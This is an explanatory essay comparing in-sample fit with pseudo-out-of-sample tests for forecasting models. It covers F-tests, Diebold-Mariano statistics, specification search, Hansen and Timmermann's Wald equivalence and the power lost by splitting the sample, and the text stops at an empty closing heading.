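# Out-of-sample tests and in-sample fit as evidence about forecasting models

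## What in-sample and out-of-sample tests measure

A forecasting model uses current information to predict a later value, such as next quarter's inflation, with coefficients that a researcher has estimated from past data. Two kinds of test are common. In an in-sample test, the researcher evaluates the model on the same full set of data used to estimate it. In a pseudo-out-of-sample test, the researcher estimates the model on the earlier part of the data and scores its predictions of the later part. The test is called "pseudo" because the later data already exist and the researcher can look at them. In a genuine forecast, someone records the prediction before anyone knows the outcome.

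Many applied economists trust out-of-sample tests more than in-sample fit because a model that fits old data for bad reasons will struggle to predict new data. Some econometricians think this view is mostly wrong and that splitting the data wastes it. The debate developed around quarterly and monthly economic series, but it matters more when the record is short, and records of AI progress are very short.

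### A line and a curve

The eight invented yearly measurements 10, 13, 13, 16, 21, 21, 26 and 26 scatter around a straight line. One model is that line, $y = a + bt$, where $t$ is the year. The other is a curve, $y = a + bt + ct^2$. These models are nested, which means that the smaller model is the larger one with some coefficients set to zero (here, $c=0$).

For the in-sample comparison, fit both to all eight points by least squares, choosing the coefficients that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. The line leaves a sum of 10.90 and the curve 10.81. The curve can't lose this contest, because least squares is always free to pick $c=0$ and reproduce the line. So raw fit is not yet a test. The standard remedy is the F-test:

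$$F=\frac{(SSR_{line}-SSR_{curve})/q}{SSR_{curve}/(T-k)}$$

Here $SSR$ is the sum of squared errors, $q$ the number of extra coefficients (1), $T$ the number of observations (8) and $k$ the number of coefficients in the larger model (3). The result is about 0.04. It would have to exceed 6.6 for the bend to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

If we fit both models to only the first five points, as we would have in year five, the curve fits better, with a sum of squared errors of 3.2 against 6.7 for the line. For years six to eight, the line predicts 22.1, 24.6 and 27.1, and the curve predicts 25.6, 31.6 and 38.6. The actual values are 21, 26 and 26. The curve's predictions are too high because a high value in year five bent it upwards, and extrapolation magnified the bend.

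The forecast origin is the last date whose data the forecaster can use, which is year five in this exercise. The sample split, $\rho$, is the share of the data reserved for the first estimation, here 5/8. Researchers usually forecast from more than one origin. Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, describe the normal routine: estimate on data through the last quarter of 1989, forecast the first quarter of 1990, add that quarter to the data, re-estimate, and repeat to the end of the record. This is an expanding window. A rolling window also moves forward but keeps the same number of observations, dropping the oldest as it adds the newest. Under either scheme, the researcher must choose among models using only the data available at the origin, because otherwise later data leak into the forecast.

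The mean squared errors for the invented series are these:

| Procedure | Line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to all eight points | 1.36 | 1.35 |
| Fit to the first five points | 1.34 | 0.64 |
| Forecasts of years 6–8, one estimation on years 1–5 | 1.46 | 70.4 |
| Forecasts of years 6–8, expanding window | 2.60 | 11.5 |
| Forecasts of years 6–8, rolling window of five | 4.17 | 9.00 |

The line does better in every forecasting comparison, but the result in the last row depends on where the evaluation starts. The curve does worse there only because of its forecast for year six. If the evaluation starts one year later, the curve does better, at 2.92 against 5.65, with the same data and models. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, write that the literature offers little guidance on where best to split the sample. They note that a later split improves the coefficient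 estimates but leaves fewer forecasts to score.

### When a difference counts

In any finite record one forecast has to come out ahead, so a gap in average error may be luck. The usual tool for deciding is the Diebold-Mariano statistic, which Diebold and Mariano (1991), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, proposed as a test of the hypothesis that two forecasts are equally accurate. For each date, take the loss from the first forecast's error (its square, for instance) minus the loss from the second's. The statistic is the mean of these differences divided by its standard error:

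$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma_{\bar d}},\qquad d_t=L(e_{1t})-L(e_{2t})$$

If the forecasts are equally good, and the differences have a stable mean and variance, the statistic roughly follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. In the expanding-window exercise above, the curve's squared error exceeds the line's by 19.95, then falls short by 2.86, then exceeds it by 9.71. The mean difference is 8.9 and its ordinary standard error is about 6.6, which gives a ratio of 1.35, well below the conventional threshold of 1.96. The difference is therefore not statistically significant, even though the curve's mean squared error is more than four times the line's. Three forecasts are also far too few for the normal approximation.

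Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, insists that the Diebold-Mariano statistic is for comparing forecasts, not models. The forecasts may come from surveys, financial markets or expert judgment rather than a model. Most of the later literature nevertheless used the statistic to compare models, by generating pseudo-out-of-sample forecasts from each and comparing those. When forecasts depend on estimated coefficients, the estimation adds another source of variation, and the standard normal critical values may no longer apply. This is a particular problem for nested models, for which econometricians have worked out separate critical values.

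The size of a test is how often it rejects a true null hypothesis, and its power is how often it rejects a false one. A test with the correct size can still be nearly useless if its power is low, because it will rarely detect an effect that exists.

### One large model, or many models

Warnings about "fitting the noise" usually cover two different problems, and much of the dispute turns on keeping them apart.

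Overfitting in the strict sense can happen with a single model. If a regression includes $k$ predictors that are unrelated to the outcome, least squares will still give them nonzero coefficients that improve the fit. Hansen and Timmermann derive the size of the effect in a simple case in *Comment*, their 2015 reply to Diebold. On average, the superfluous coefficients reduce the sum of squared errors by $k$ times the noise variance on the data used for estimation, and raise it by the same amount on a fresh sample of the same size and design. The cause is estimation error, the gap between the estimated coefficients and their population values, which are zero in this case.

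Irrelevant predictors inflate in-sample fit, so someone who looks only at fit will be misled by a large model. An F-test allows for this because its critical value reflects the number of extra coefficients. With $k$ worthless predictors, it still gives a false positive only about 5% of the time. Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, emphasize that irrelevant variables do not change the size of the test in large samples, even though they inflate fit.

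Specification search can produce misleading results even when the published model is small. Suppose a researcher has twenty candidate predictors, all worthless and unrelated to one another, and tests each in its own regression. Each t-test has a 5% false-alarm rate, so the chance that at least one predictor looks significant is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. If the researcher publishes only that regression, readers see a model with one predictor and a respectable t-statistic. The standard critical value is not adjusted for the nineteen unreported regressions. Testing all twenty predictors jointly in one regression returns the false-alarm rate to 5%.

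Inoue and Kilian observe that this search doesn't require a dishonest researcher, because it's enough for several people to try different predictors independently and for journals to publish the significant results. They define an unreliable test as one whose actual size exceeds its stated size, and by that definition search makes ordinary in-sample tests unreliable. It can do the same to pseudo-out-of-sample tests, since a researcher who dislikes the score on the later data can go back and try another predictor. Hansen and Timmermann accept this but think it is harder to get a spurious result from a pseudo-out-of-sample test. How much harder depends on how many models are tried, how large they are and how long the record is.

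### Three questions about a predictor

A researcher might want to learn at least three things from how well a variable does on one of these tests.

A researcher may want to know whether a variable has predictive content in the population, meaning that its coefficient would differ from zero with unlimited data. Full-sample t-tests and F-tests address this directly. Many pseudo-out-of-sample tests built for nested models also address it, though less obviously. As Clark and McCracken explain, those tests in effect check whether the larger model's extra coefficients are zero, and they can favour the larger model even when the smaller one had the lower forecast error in the data at hand. This can happen because the tests allow for estimation error, most of which would disappear with a very long record.

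A forecaster with a short record has the more practical question of which model will predict better when estimated on the available data. The answer can differ from the answer to the population question, as the line and curve illustrate. Suppose the true relationship has a bend of size $c$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. When forecasting year six from the first five years, leaving out the bend adds $49c^2$ to the expected squared error, while estimating it from the five points adds $49\sigma^2/14$. The curve therefore forecasts better only if $c$ is larger than $\sigma/\sqrt{14}$, which is 0.40 when $\sigma=1.5$. By year eight, the threshold for the next forecast has dropped to $\sigma/\sqrt{168}$, or about 0.12. If the true bend is 0.2, the line therefore forecasts better than the curve in year five and worse in year eight, even though it is the wrong description in both years.

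Inoue and Kilian draw the same distinction and confine their 2002 argument to the population question, because a misspecified model can produce the better forecasts. Researchers can approach the forecaster's question with information criteria, which penalize a model's full-sample fit for each coefficient and don't require splitting the data, or with tests on the forecasts themselves. Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, sort the current tests along these lines. Some tests take the forecasts as given and so evaluate a whole method, including the estimator and the choice of window. Others correct for estimation error and come closer to evaluating the model alone.

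A relationship may be real, and strong enough to be worth estimating, but still not hold next year. Econometricians call a change in a relationship over time structural change. A full-sample regression is poorly suited to detecting it because the regression assigns one coefficient to the whole period. If the true coefficient was 2 for the first half of the sample and 0 for the second, the estimate may be around 1 and look highly significant. Stock and Watson recommend pseudo-out-of-sample evaluation largely because it can detect coefficients that shift towards the end of the sample.

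A single average over the evaluation period can hide that a model was better in some years and worse in others. Demetrescu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running US panel. Its members typically beat simple statistical forecasts mainly during recessions and did about as well as those forecasts in calmer times. Because recessions tend to be short, a test of average accuracy often misses this pattern. Neither in-sample nor out-of-sample tests include data after the last observation, so neither can detect a break that comes next year.

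### Where the preference came from

People who prefer out-of-sample tests usually cite *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption* (1980), in which Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee examined whether national advertising raises consumer spending or whether firms simply advertise more when spending is high. They used Granger's definition of causation, under which advertising causes consumption if adding data on past advertising improves forecasts already based on past consumption. They write in the abstract that "a sound and natural approach" to testing this must rely primarily on out-of-sample forecasting.

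They had 80 quarterly observations, from 1956 to 1975. They built their models on the first 60 and kept the last 20 for the test. One preliminary model, which used past advertising to help predict consumption, shows why they were wary of in-sample fit. Its error variance was 13% lower than a model without advertising had over the first 60 quarters, but its mean squared error was 11% higher over the last 20. Forecasts in the other direction held up better, with past consumption reducing the error in forecasting advertising by 26% over the last 20 quarters. The evidence was significant at a little under the 9.2% level, which they called "hardly overwhelming".

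Their first reason is that if causation is defined in terms of forecasting, a forecasting test is the natural one. This rests partly on the choice of definition, and someone who defines causation differently need not accept it. Their second reason is that they built models by trying many formulations and keeping what worked. They thought that by the end, most of the real information in the first 60 quarters had gone into choosing the model, so testing it on those same quarters would count the evidence twice. An F-test with the textbook critical value does not correct for such unreported choices.

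The best-known statement of the preference for out-of-sample tests is in Stock and Watson's textbook *Introduction to Econometrics*, which Hansen and Timmermann quote: "The ultimate test of a forecasting model is its out-of-sample performance". Stock and Watson mean its performance in real time, after it has been estimated, and they present the pseudo-out-of-sample exercise as a way to simulate that. In their survey from the same period, they are more concerned with instability than with search, and argue that in-sample significance gives little assurance that a relationship is stable. The two standard authorities for out-of-sample testing therefore have somewhat different dangers in mind, and evidence that it guards against one would not show that it guards against the other.

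Ashley and colleagues also recognized that confining the test to a separate period leaves fewer observations to test with. They wrote that if they did the study again, they would probably divide the 80 quarters more evenly. Inoue and Kilian later based their case against the practice on this loss of information.

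## The theoretical case that splitting the sample loses power

Applied researchers often find that a predictor is statistically significant in the full sample but does not significantly improve pseudo-out-of-sample forecasts. Many conclude that the in-sample result was spurious. Inoue and Kilian offer another explanation: the predictor may be real, and the out-of-sample test may have missed it because splitting the data discarded information. To support this, they first argue that the two kinds of test are equally good at avoiding false positives, which leaves power as the only reason to prefer one.

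### False positives

When the researcher chose the two nested models before looking at the data, the F-test's allowance for extra coefficients is enough to guard against overfitting. In a long record, one extra coefficient is significant at the 5% level only if adding it lowers the sum of squared errors by at least about 3.8 times the noise variance. The threshold rises to 6.0 times for two extra coefficients tested jointly and 18.3 times for ten. Inoue and Kilian conclude that, for a given pair of nested models, there is no reason to expect the in-sample test to protect less against overfitting than an out-of-sample test.

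Specification search is the harder case. Inoue and Kilian think both kinds of test are vulnerable to it, because a researcher who has seen the forecast scores can still change the model. She can also change the start date of the evaluation. Hansen and Timmermann report that searching over that date alone can more than quadruple a 5% false-positive rate.

When the set of models a researcher tried is known, a stricter critical value can correct for the search in both in-sample and out-of-sample tests. Inoue and Kilian take the largest test statistic among all the candidate models and compare it with the distribution of that maximum when no candidate has predictive power. With two independent predictors and a 10% test, the required t-statistic rises from 1.64 to 1.95. With twenty predictors and a 5% test, it rises from 1.96 to 3.02. They derive the corresponding distributions for out-of-sample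 statistics too. With these critical values, both tests have the correct size in large samples.

This step requires knowing which models people tried. A researcher who remembers only three of thirty regressions can't compute the right critical value, and a reader of the published paper has even less information. Inoue and Kilian find that the tests are equally reliable after a proper correction, but they write that it is unclear how to rank them without one. Hansen and Timmermann later used simulations to argue that the in-sample test is more misleading when uncorrected.

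### The power study

If both tests have the correct size, the better one is the one that more often detects a real relationship. Inoue and Kilian compared them by simulation, using this regression:

$$y_t=\alpha+\beta w_t+u_t,\qquad \beta=\frac{c}{\sqrt{T}}$$

The smaller model sets $\beta=0$. The predictor $w_t$ is persistent, with each value equal to 0.9 times the previous one plus a random shock. The variances are close to those in empirical work on asset prices and exchange rates.

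The coefficient shrinks as the sample size $T$ grows because, if it were fixed, every reasonable test would have power near 100% in a very long record, leaving no differences in power to compare. Dividing by $\sqrt{T}$ keeps the problem equally hard at every sample size. For example, $c=2.5$ means a coefficient of 0.25 in a record of 100 observations, where the predictor explains about 3% of the outcome's variance.

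They compared two in-sample tests, the ordinary F-test and a one-sided t-test, with four out-of-sample tests. Two measure how much the larger model reduces squared forecast errors. The other two are encompassing tests, which check whether the larger model's forecasts contain useful information that the smaller model's forecasts lack. Each type had a split-sample version, which estimates the coefficients once, and a recursive version, which re-estimates them over an expanding window. The first estimation used between 30% and 70% of the data. They ran all tests at the 10% level and computed each rejection rate using 20,000 draws from the tests' large-sample distributions.

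Without a search, both in-sample tests had higher power than all four out-of-sample tests, for every effect size and every split. No out-of-sample test was consistently the best. The results were very similar when Inoue and Kilian changed the predictor's persistence and the variances.

The one-sided t-test had the largest advantage, partly because it uses information about the sign of the coefficient, which economic theory often predicts. Standard exchange-rate models, for instance, imply that a currency above its equilibrium value should fall. A one-sided test counts only evidence in the predicted direction, and Inoue and Kilian knew of no out-of-sample test that could do the same. The gain is considerable even among in-sample tests. At $c=2.5$, Inoue and Kilian's formulas give a power of about 70% for the one-sided test and 57% for the two-sided one. The F-test is therefore a fairer basis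 for judging how much power splitting the sample loses, and it too had more power than the out-of-sample tests in every case.

The second experiment added a search over two candidate predictors, one real and one worthless, and all the tests used critical values corrected for the choice between them. The one-sided t-test still had the highest power throughout, and the F-test still beat the split-sample tests. But whether the recursive tests beat the F-test depended on the combination of effect size and split. Inoue and Kilian concede that no general recommendation is possible between those two, and they don't explain why the ranking changes. A search over two candidates is also very small, so the experiment is weak evidence about a literature that has tried hundreds of predictors.

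These simulations are in the draft of July 2002. The paper went through two more versions, and the claims in its abstract changed. The draft claims higher power for in-sample tests "in many cases of practical interest". The working paper of November 2002 drops that qualification and adds that unstable coefficients do not plausibly explain the gap between in-sample and out-of-sample results. The published article, in volume 23 of *Econometric Reviews*, restores a qualification ("in many situations") and extends the argument to models whose dynamics are wrong even when the predictor is worthless. The draft had left such models for future research, noting that out-of-sample tests might have an advantage there. All three abstracts conclude that in-sample results "will typically be more credible". Later authors usually cite the published article, dated 2004 or 2005.

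### The out-of-sample statistic as a difference of two Wald statistics

A simulation shows that one test beats another in the cases simulated, but not why. Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, supply much of the reason. They study the recursive statistic that measures the reduction in squared forecast errors, which is one of the four in Inoue and Kilian's study:

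$$T_n=\frac{\sum_{t=n_\rho+1}^{n}\left(e_{small,t}^2-e_{large,t}^2\right)}{\hat\sigma^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations, $n_\rho$ is the number used in the first estimation (a share $\rho$ of the total), the $e$ terms are forecast errors, and $\hat\sigma^2$ is an estimate of the noise variance. A positive value means the larger model forecast better.

The other ingredient is the Wald statistic, a standard in-sample measure of the evidence that some coefficients differ from zero. For one coefficient it is the squared t-statistic:

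$$W=\left(\frac{\hat\beta}{se(\hat\beta)}\right)^2$$

For several coefficients, the version used here is the reduction in the sum of squared errors from adding them, divided by the noise variance. In large samples it is $q$ times the F-statistic, where $q$ is the number of extra coefficients. Write $W_n$ for the Wald statistic on the full sample and $W_{n_\rho}$ for the one on the first share $\rho$ alone. For nested models whose noise variance is constant (homoscedastic errors), the theorem is

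$$T_n= W_n-W_{n_\rho}+q\log\rho+\text{a remainder that vanishes as } n \text{ grows}$$

So a long sequence of re-estimated models and forecasts comes down, in large samples, to two ordinary regressions. Hansen and Timmermann call this surprising, but the proof is short enough to follow in the simplest case. Let the smaller model always forecast zero, and let the larger model forecast the average of all past observations. Suppose the true mean is zero and the noise variance is $\sigma^2$. Write $S_t$ for the running total $y_1+\dots+y_t$. In a long record the larger model's forecast for date $t$ is very nearly $S_{t-1}/t$, so its gain over the smaller model at that date is

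$$y_t^2-\left(y_t-\frac{S_{t-1}}{t}\right)^2=\frac{2S_{t-1}y_t}{t}-\frac{S_{t-1}^2}{t^2}$$

Because $S_t=S_{t-1}+y_t$, squaring both sides gives $2S_{t-1}y_t=S_t^2-S_{t-1}^2-y_t^2$. Substitute this and add up the gains from date $n_\rho+1$ to date $n$. There are three sums:

$$\sum\frac{S_t^2-S_{t-1}^2}{t}\;-\;\sum\frac{S_{t-1}^2}{t^2}\;-\;\sum\frac{y_t^2}{t}$$

Most of the terms in the first sum cancel in neighbouring pairs. What remains is $S_n^2/n-S_{n_\rho}^2/n_\rho$, plus a remainder that the second sum cancels almost exactly. The third sum is close to $\sigma^2\log(n/n_\rho)$, which equals $-\sigma^2\log\rho$. Dividing everything by $\sigma^2$ gives

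$$T_n\approx\frac{S_n^2}{n\sigma^2}-\frac{S_{n_\rho}^2}{n_\rho\sigma^2}+\log\rho$$

The first term is the squared t-statistic for the mean on the full sample, and the second is the same statistic on the first part of the sample. The logarithm comes from estimation error. A mean estimated from $t$ observations adds about $\sigma^2/t$ to the expected squared forecast error, and these additions sum to $\sigma^2\log(1/\rho)$ over the evaluation period. The general proof follows the same steps with matrices.

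For a numerical case, suppose a researcher has 200 quarters of data and wants to know whether two extra predictors have any value. She uses the first 100 quarters for the initial estimation, so $\rho=0.5$ and $q=2$. The Wald statistic is 8.0 on the full sample and 5.5 on the first half. The theorem then gives

$$T_n\approx 8.0-5.5+2\log 0.5=1.11$$

The larger model reduced the sum of squared forecast errors by about 1.1 times the noise variance. With two extra coefficients, Hansen and Timmermann's results give a 5% critical value of $2\log\rho+2\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\log 10$, which is 1.87 here. Since 1.1 is below this, the out-of-sample test doesn't reject the hypothesis that the predictors are worthless (the p-value is about 0.085). The full-sample test does reject it, because its statistic of 8.0 is above the critical value of 5.99 (the p-value is about 0.018).

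Now suppose the full-sample statistic is still 8.0 but the Wald statistic for the first half is only 0.5. The out-of-sample statistic rises to 6.1 and its p-value drops to about 0.0025. The total evidence for a constant coefficient is the same in both cases, but the out-of-sample statistic is lower in the first because it subtracts early evidence, and much of the evidence there came early. If the coefficient really is constant, whether the evidence comes early or late is a matter of chance, so a test that depends on the timing is noisier than necessary.

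The approximation works well at sample sizes common in economics. Hansen and Timmermann simulated six kinds of data with 200 observations, some with changing noise variance or correlated errors. The correlation between the actual out-of-sample statistic and the Wald expression was between 0.93 and 0.98, even when as few as 34 forecasts were evaluated.

### How much data a split costs

The theorem also shows how power depends on the split. If the extra predictors have a real effect, the full-sample Wald statistic rises on average by the noncentrality, $\lambda$. This measures how far the true coefficients are from zero relative to the precision of the estimates, and it grows in proportion to the number of observations. The Wald statistic on the first part of the sample uses a share $\rho$ of the data, so it rises on average by $\rho\lambda$. The out-of-sample statistic is the difference between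 the two, so it rises on average by only $(1-\rho)\lambda$.

The noise in the statistic also depends on the split. The two Wald statistics share data and so are correlated. When the predictors are worthless, Hansen and Timmermann show that the statistic behaves in large samples like

$$\sqrt{1-\rho}\,(X-Y)+q\log\rho$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are independent chi-squared variables with $q$ degrees of freedom. Its spread is proportional to $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. Dividing the average rise by this spread gives the effective noncentrality:

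$$\frac{(1-\rho)\lambda}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}=\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\lambda$$

Reserving more data for the first estimation therefore lowers power. If one researcher reserves three quarters of the data (a late split) and another reserves one quarter (an early split), the ratio of the first's effective noncentrality to the second's is $\sqrt{0.25}/\sqrt{0.75}=1/\sqrt3$, or about 0.58. Since $\lambda$ is proportional to the sample size, the late split loses as much power as discarding about 42% of the sample and then splitting early. Equivalently, as Hansen and Timmermann's 2013 draft reports, a researcher using the late split would need 73% more data to match the power of the early one.

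That figure compares two splits with each other. It doesn't give the cost of splitting at all, but the same theory does. Take two extra coefficients, a 5% test and an effect with $\lambda=10$, which the full-sample Wald test detects 82% of the time. When the effect is real, $X$ and $Y$ become noncentral, with noncentralities $\lambda(1+\sqrt{1-\rho})/2$ and $\lambda(1-\sqrt{1-\rho})/2$, and the powers follow:

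| Test | Power | Share of the data with which the full-sample test has the same power |
|---|---|---|
| Full-sample Wald test | 82% | 100% |
| Out-of-sample, $\rho=0.25$ | 70% | 78% |
| Out-of-sample, $\rho=0.50$ | 61% | 64% |
| Out-of-sample, $\rho=0.75$ | 49% | 49% |

For an effect of this size, splitting at the midpoint loses about as much power as discarding a third of the data, and splitting at three quarters loses about as much as discarding half. The 42% figure is slightly off for power, because the early split has a power of about 48% on 58% of the data, while the late split has about 49% on all of it.

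Hansen and Timmermann warn against reading the result as advice to start forecasting almost immediately, because the theory requires enough early data to estimate the first set of coefficients sensibly. When $\rho$ is close to zero, the first forecasts come from nearly arbitrary coefficients.

The table also bears on the pattern Inoue and Kilian set out to explain, in which predictors are significant in-sample but not out-of-sample. With a midpoint split, the in-sample test detects the effect 82% of the time and the out-of-sample test 61% of the time, so at least a fifth of researchers studying this real relationship would see that pattern. If the predictors were worthless and there had been no search, at most 5% would see it, because only 5% would get a significant in-sample result. The pattern is therefore at least four times as likely with a real effect of this size as with no effect,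 so it is evidence against spurious predictability.

Searching over predictors can reverse this. A researcher who reports the best of twenty worthless predictors will have a significant in-sample result more often than not, and many of those results would fail out of sample. How convincing Inoue and Kilian's explanation is in a particular literature therefore depends heavily on how much researchers searched, which is usually unknown.

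Both sides agree that splitting the sample loses power. Diebold, who prefers full-sample criteria for choosing between models, welcomed the theorem on his blog and asked how any procedure could systematically beat full-sample tests of nested hypotheses. Hansen and Timmermann, who defend out-of-sample evaluation, write that their own result raises "serious questions" about using it to test whether coefficients are zero. They defend it because it shows how estimation error affects forecasts in real time, and because they think searching through many models is less likely to produce a misleadingly good result out of sample. They say both benefits come with a loss of power.

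### Where the results apply

Some of these conclusions need much weaker assumptions than others. An F-test allows for extra coefficients, and it has exactly the right size even with eight observations if the noise is normal, independent and of constant variance and the predictors are fixed in advance. The critical values for the out-of-sample tests are not guaranteed to be accurate in short records. Inoue and Kilian acknowledge that their comparison assumes a large sample and that many applications have small ones. They suggest the bootstrap, which approximates the correct critical values by simulating many artificial data sets in which the predictor is worthless. In the published article they write that this effectively eliminates errors of size in practice.

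The correction for search requires linear models as well as an honest list of what people tried. Ten predictors give a finite number of linear regressions, but Inoue and Kilian note that allowing nonlinear models makes the number of possible models infinite, and their method for computing critical values no longer works. Hansen and Timmermann's theorem is also about linear regressions, estimated by least squares and scored by squared error. A version of it covers non-nested models, using two pairs of statistics instead of one, but the result about power applies only to nested models.

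Both papers also assume that predictors behave in roughly the same way throughout the sample. Inoue and Kilian require them to be stationary, meaning that their statistical properties don't change over time. Hansen and Timmermann need information about the coefficients to accumulate at a steady rate. A time trend violates both conditions, because later observations carry much more information about the slope or the bend than early ones do. For example, with the line and the curve fitted to eight invented measurements, the curve's squared errors over the three expanding-window forecasts exceeded the line's by 26.8 in total. That makes the out-of-sample statistic about -12.4, while the Wald formula gives about -2. The trend and the tiny sample each cause some of the discrepancy, and either is reason enough not to apply the 42% figure to a short trending series.

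A changing noise variance is a smaller problem, and it favours the in-sample test. The Wald relationship still holds, but the constant is no longer $q\log\rho$, and the critical values depend on features of the data that the researcher must estimate. A full-sample Wald test can handle this with standard errors that remain valid when the variance changes.

The power ranking depends most on the assumption that the coefficients are constant. The out-of-sample statistic loses power because it subtracts the early sample's evidence, which is worth as much as later evidence only if the relationship stayed the same. If the relationship changed, the ranking can depend on when and how it changed.

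## Simulations of how easily each test is fooled by searching over models

Inoue and Kilian did not rank in-sample and out-of-sample tests for the case where a researcher has tried many models and nobody corrects for the search, which is the usual case for readers of published work. Diebold conceded that fooling pseudo-out-of-sample procedures through such a search "may be harder, if certainly not impossible." Hansen and Timmermann, in their reply to him, used simulations to measure how much harder it is.

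### A search among worthless predictors

The simulation uses 50 observations of pure noise and a pool of $K$ candidate predictors, all unrelated to the outcome and to one another. A simulated researcher tries every model that uses exactly $k$ of the $K$ candidates and reports the one that most reduces the sum of squared errors, compared with using no predictors. The in-sample version estimates and scores each model on the same 50 observations. The out-of-sample version takes the coefficients from a separate, independent sample. In either version, the reported model succeeds if the reduction exceeds the usual 5% critical value, which is 3.84 times the noise variance for one predictor and 9.49 times for four. The simulation was run 100,000 times for models with one to four predictors.

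When there is only one possible model, the in-sample test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, as it should. With 25 candidate predictors, the rate is above 70% for every model size tested. Out of sample, the chance of a false success with four-predictor models doesn't reach 5% until the researcher has a pool of 20 candidates, which allows 4,845 different models.

The figure of 4,845 overstates the protection because all of those models are combinations of the same 20 predictors. Their scores are therefore closely related, and 20 is a better measure of how much searching took place. The protection is also weaker for smaller models. With one predictor per model, it takes only about eight candidates to reach 5%.

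### Why chance helps one test and hurts the other

A single predictor $x$ is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose $x$ is scaled so that its squares sum to one, and the noise variance is one. The least-squares coefficient is then $a=\sum x_iy_i$, which is standard normal if the predictor is worthless. Using the predictor lowers the sum of squared errors on the same data by $a^2$, so it can't make the in-sample fit worse.

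Now apply the same coefficient to fresh outcomes $y'$, and write $b=\sum x_iy_i'$ for the coefficient those outcomes would have given. The reduction in squared errors is

$$\sum y_i'^2-\sum (y_i'-ax_i)^2=2ab-a^2$$

Since $a$ and $b$ are independent, $2ab$ averages zero, so the expected gain is $+1$ on the old data and $-1$ on the new. With $k$ predictors, the gap grows from 2 to $2k$, which is the penalty in Akaike's information criterion.

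A worthless predictor passes the out-of-sample test only if the gain $2ab-a^2$ exceeds 3.84. Whatever the value of $a$, this requires $b$ to have the same sign as $a$ and be at least 1.96 in size, so the new data must contain, by luck, a correlation that would be significant on its own. The chance of passing is at most 2.5% for any first estimate, and about 0.6% averaged over all possible first estimates. For a single four-predictor model with a threshold of 9.49, the chance is about 1 in 2,800.

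### The winner's curse

Given $a$, the expected gain on new data is exactly $-a^2$. Each unit of spurious fit therefore reduces accuracy on new data by one unit on average. Hansen (2010) proves in an unpublished draft, *A Winner's Curse for Econometric Models*, that this holds in large samples for a broad class of models, not only for regressions. It matters most when a researcher picks the best-fitting model from many candidates, because that model is likely to have a great deal of spurious fit.

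Hansen illustrates this with up to 20 one-predictor regressions in which every predictor is worthless. When all 20 are compared, the regression that fits best has an expected sum of squared errors of 104.9 on new data, compared with 101.0 for one picked at random and 100.0 for the one that fits worst. Akaike's penalty adjusts for the extra coefficient but not for choosing the best fit among 20 regressions, so a researcher using it would expect 97.2 from the chosen regression. The example is extreme because no candidate is really better than any other, so only spurious fit can determine which one is chosen. When some candidates are much better than the rest, the best fit may well identify one of them.

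Hansen's study of five US interest rates avoids this artificiality. He fitted models to the odd months from 1960 to 2008 and scored them on the even months, and vice versa. He measured fit by the log-likelihood, which is higher when a model fits better. In the least restricted version of the model, increasing the number of lags from two to twelve raised the log-likelihood for the odd months from 2,953 to 3,253 when the coefficients were also estimated on the odd months. When they were estimated on the even months, the same increase in lags lowered it from 2,874 to 2,699. Odd and even months cover the same decades, so a change in the economy is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

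A second application is harder to interpret. Hansen took 131 US macroeconomic series and added to a simple forecasting model of each one whichever of 260 further variables most improved the fit over 1960–1994. For the unemployment rate, the added variable lowered the mean squared error of one-year-ahead predictions from 1.02 to 0.55 on those data but raised it from 0.26 to 0.56 on later data. The later forecasts also got worse for six of the other eight series he reports individually. But if the errors were independent, the best of 260 worthless variables would lower the mean squared error over 420 months by only about 2%. Slow-moving series and overlapping one-year forecasts produce much larger chance fits than that, but some of the relationships may have been real and then changed, and Hansen's results can't distinguish between these explanations.

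### Whether a stricter in-sample threshold would do as well

The protection that Hansen and Timmermann find depends on comparing the out-of-sample result with a standard critical value, which makes no allowance for the larger model's estimation error. They write that the argument is "clearly not as forceful" with tests that do make that allowance.

In the one-predictor formulas, an out-of-sample test has a true false-alarm rate of 5% at a threshold of about 1.65, not 3.84. The table compares out-of-sample tests at these two thresholds with a full-sample test, which uses both halves of the data. The full-sample test is shown at its usual threshold and at a stricter one chosen to match the low false-alarm rate of the out-of-sample test at 3.84. Power is for a real predictor whose full-sample t-statistic averages 3.2.

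| Test | False alarms, one candidate | False alarms, best of 25 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-sample, threshold 3.84 | 5% | 72% | 89% |
| Out-of-sample, threshold 3.84 | 0.6% | 15% | 51% |
| Out-of-sample, threshold 1.65 | 5% | 72% | 71% |
| Full-sample, threshold 7.4 | 0.6% | 15% | 67% |

When the out-of-sample test uses its correct critical value, a search over 25 candidates fools it exactly as often as it fools the in-sample test. In this design, the out-of-sample test's protection against such a search comes entirely from the stricter threshold, which also lowers the test's power from 71% to 51%. A researcher can be equally strict by requiring a full-sample t-statistic of about 2.7, and will then detect the real predictor 67% of the time.

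The simulations don't refute Inoue and Kilian, but they do show that an uncorrected out-of-sample result is harder to produce by searching than an in-sample one. This is useful to a reader who sees only the published result. The out-of-sample test automatically becomes stricter as the model gets larger, but not as more models are searched. With 200 worthless candidate models, the out-of-sample test at the standard threshold gives a false alarm 72% of the time, the same rate as the in-sample test with 25.

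In 1983, before Inoue and Kilian, Michael Lovell suggested a simpler correction for a known search. Under his rule, a researcher who searches over $N$ predictors and wants a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ tests each one at the level $\alpha/N$. Clark (2000) found in the simulations in *Can Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons Help Prevent Overfitting?* that this kept false alarms close to the intended rate, but he notes that studies use it only occasionally.

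One argument for out-of-sample comparison doesn't depend on the threshold. *Out-of-sample comparisons of overfit models* (2014) shows that in regressions where the number of predictors is a sizeable share of the number of observations, out-of-sample tests, unlike standard full-sample tests, can be used for inference about a model's future accuracy. Forecasters care about that accuracy, but Inoue and Kilian address a question about the population.

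### Data that the search never touched

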